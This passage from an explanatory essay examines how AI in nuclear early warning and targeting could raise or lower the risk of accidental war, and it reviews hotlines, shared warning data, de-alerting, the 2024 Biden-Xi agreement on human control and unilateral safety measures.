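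The earlier calculation also supports the view that better detection can reduce the risk. If better sensors cut the daily chance of a false alarm from 1% to 0.1%, the risk over a 30-day crisis would fall to 6% even if neither side checked its alarms, and to 0.6% if both did. Earlier detection also gives leaders more time to check. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that warnings about AI and nuclear war generally rest on strongly negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. Leaders who doubt the data may rush to act, but they may also decide to wait.

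A satellite that watches for launches gives a country more time without taking any from its rival, but software that searches images for mobile launchers before they fire threatens the weapons the rival is counting on for retaliation. If the rival believes the search will succeed, it has a stronger reason to fire early. According to RAND's 2020 commentary, Russia was likely to see autonomous weapons as a similar threat, because they could attack radars and command networks that also serve its nuclear forces. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment told Keating that a rapid American victory in a war over Taiwan, won through better use of AI, could put pressure on China to use nuclear weapons right away.

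### Ways to gain time

The Geneva talks deal with conventional weapons, so limits on AI in nuclear warning would have to come from elsewhere, and formal arms control is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference ended without consensus, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The same paper suggests agreements on AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other nuclear agreements.

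The main achievement so far is the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no means of verification, sets no minimum time for the decision, and does not require a second source of data. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast asked what a human in the loop means if that person's information all comes from AI. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that AI was on the agenda for Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do next.

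Hotlines let leaders ask about an alarm before they respond to it. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1976 they agreed on a format for urgent messages about nuclear incidents, a document the National Security Archive has since published. A hotline helps only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

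Sharing warning data would go further, because each side could see what the other's sensors had detected. The United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to open a joint centre for this in Moscow, but it never opened. Such a centre would be most useful against honest mistakes. In a severe crisis, each side might suspect the other of sending false data.

Leaders have less reason to rush a decision if their forces can survive an attack. A country with missiles on hidden submarines can leave an alarm unanswered and still retaliate later, whereas missiles in known silos may not survive. Some critics want the United States to take its silo-based Minuteman missiles off high alert, so that nobody could launch them within minutes of a false warning. Opponents usually object that a race to put them back on alert could make a crisis worse. Nuclear-armed states are mostly spending on stronger forces instead.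 France plans a larger arsenal, and the United States is building the Golden Dome missile defence. Such a defence might let American leaders wait longer, but a rival that feared losing its ability to retaliate could feel more pressure to fire first.

Countries can take some of these steps without an agreement. After the 1980 alarms, NORAD changed its test messages so that they no longer looked like attack reports, and the bomber command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' before sending crews to their aircraft. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that experts in a wargame about drones in the South China Sea thought the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed ships and aircraft even if China refused to, because caution on one side would still reduce accidents. In the calculation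 above, one country's checks alone cut the risk from 45% to 28%. But safe navigation rules place little burden on a navy, while a country that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may see even a short check as too dangerous.
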